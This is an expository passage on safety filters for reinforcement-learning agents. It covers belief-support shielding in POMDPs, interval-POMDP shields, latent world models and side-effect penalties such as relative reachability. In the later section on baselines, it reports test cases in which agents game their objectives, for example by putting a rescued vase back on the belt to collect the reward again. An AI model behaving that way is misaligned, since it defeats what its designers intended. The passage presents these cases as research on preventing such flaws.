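### A state description that leaves something out

Suppose the rock at Ledge is wet in a tenth of runs. On wet rock the robot slips with probability 0.1, and on dry rock it never slips. The average slip probability is 0.01, as in the five-state model, so every calculation on that model is unchanged. With a 1% limit, a filter that tracks the remaining risk allows two certain crossings. The crash probability averaged over all runs is within the limit, but on wet rock it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

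Runs can reveal this even though nothing in the model does. In an MDP, the chance of a slip at Ledge doesn't depend on what happened earlier. But in this example, a robot that has slipped and recovered must be on wet rock, so it slips on the next crossing with probability 0.1, compared with about 0.009 after a smooth first crossing. An evaluator who finds such a difference knows that the state description is missing something, but not what.

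If the designer knows about the missing variable but the robot can't observe it directly, the usual model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent receives observations that depend on the state instead of seeing the state itself. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build a zero-risk filter for this case. It keeps a list B of all the states the system could be in, known as the belief support. After action a and observation z, the new list is

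B′ = { s′ : some s in B has P(s′ | s, a) > 0, and z is possible in s′ }.

The filter allows an action only if every list of possible states that could follow still leaves the agent a safe way to continue. If the robot has a moisture sensor that never reads "dry" on wet rock, a dry reading removes "wet" from the list and the filter lets the robot cross. If the sensor can read "dry" on wet rock, even rarely, both possibilities stay on the list after a dry reading and the filter blocks the crossing.

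As with a fully observed MDP, the designer needs only a list of possible transitions. The list may include transitions that can't happen if the filter only has to avoid failure, but it must be exact if the filter also has to keep the agent out of dead ends, where the agent can't reach its goal.

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six grid worlds. Training without a filter led to 3,153 violations on average, and training with one led to none. Switching the filter off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, whereas fading it out led to 27. Giving the agent the list of possible states without the filter helped it learn but did not make it safe.

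The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about 10¹⁵ for 50 states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts, such as the quarters of a grid, and compute a filter for each. This let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) presents a method that tracks the possible states with logical formulas and reports a failure if no strategy can guarantee safety up to a chosen horizon.

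A list of possible states gives a one-in-10,000 possibility the same weight as an even chance, which can make the filter useless when sensors are noisy. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate how often a perception system misreads each state, with a margin of error. Their filter computes a set containing every belief that fits those margins and the observations so far. It allows actions that are safe with probability at least β under all of these beliefs.

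The test used an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The filter based on lists of possible states blocked almost every run from the first step. The table shows three other filters over 20 steps, each at the setting with the fewest failures in 200 runs. A run is stuck if the filter blocks every action.

| What the filter uses | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
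| one belief, from the best estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| all beliefs that fit the data | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

An evaluator who counted only failures would choose the first filter, even though it never let the aircraft finish. The third filter's guarantee is also weak. If an approved action that really is safe keeps the system in the safe set with probability γ, the system stays there for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the highest β tested, this lower bound is only 36% over 20 steps.

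All these filters depend on a model that includes the hidden variable. When a neural network learns its own state description, the variable may be missing. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax overheated. A filter trained on ordinary camera images failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had infrared images never failed.

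One proposed test measures how much of the uncertainty about whether a state is safe disappears once the observation is known. The ordinary camera removed 22% of this uncertainty, and infrared removed 80%. The camera looks much better when judged by accuracy, at 87% compared with 97% for infrared, because most of the images show safe states. An evaluator can run this test before the robot does anything dangerous, but only for a hazard that someone has thought to measure.

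A learned state description can also contain the relevant facts without clearly separating safe transitions from hazardous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divides such descriptions into cells. In a general-purpose description, almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazardous one. A filter using a description trained only on safety labels rejected about half as many safe actions as one using the general-purpose description, while missing hazards at the same rate.

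### Harm that nobody listed

A perfect filter for the wrong failure set will let the robot do anything the designer forgot to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, try to discourage such harm without a list. Their penalty measures how many options the agent's behaviour has closed off, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. If R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, the penalty for being in state x when the baseline state is b is

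d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

with the sum running over all states s. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever getting there. The table applies it to the crossing robot, with Base as the baseline.

| State | Base | Edge | Ledge | Slide | Crash | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ledge | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
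| Slide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Crash gets by far the highest penalty, although nothing in the method's input marks crashing as bad. The method can also detect damage to other things. Suppose the robot could flatten a bird's nest on its way to Edge. If the state records whether the nest is intact, there are ten states, and flattening the nest makes five of them permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the state doesn't include the nest, the penalty is zero, so this method depends on a complete state description too.

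Earlier methods penalised the agent for being unable to return to its starting state, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability fixes this, but the choice of baseline causes other problems. In one test, sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be irreversible. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it includes the vase breaking, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

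Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulated what would follow if the agent then stayed idle. In small grid worlds, this avoided both problems. They note that the exact calculation must cover every pair of states, and that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. For example, a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a penalty measured against that crash ignores any coffee the agent spills in the car.

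Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, advised against the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. They recommend a baseline in which the agent did nothing from the start. Instead of a penalty, they use a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, which in deterministic environments creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The stepwise baseline remains in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

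Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the choice of baseline an unsolved problem because each option either rewards putting the vase back on the belt or fails to reward closing the door. They also argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. An agent running a chemical plant and penalized for each kilogram of waste may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds that such methods protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that matter to the people around it.

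The agent also trades off the penalty against the reward, so the penalty's weight determines how much damage the agent will do for a given gain. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation and proves a bound on the rate of violations.

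Lindner and colleagues' most practical suggestion for an evaluator is to treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person. The evaluator can compute the penalty for every state the filter allows, show the highest-scoring ones to people who know the site, and add any real harm those people recognise to the failure set. The designer then has to recompute the safe set.
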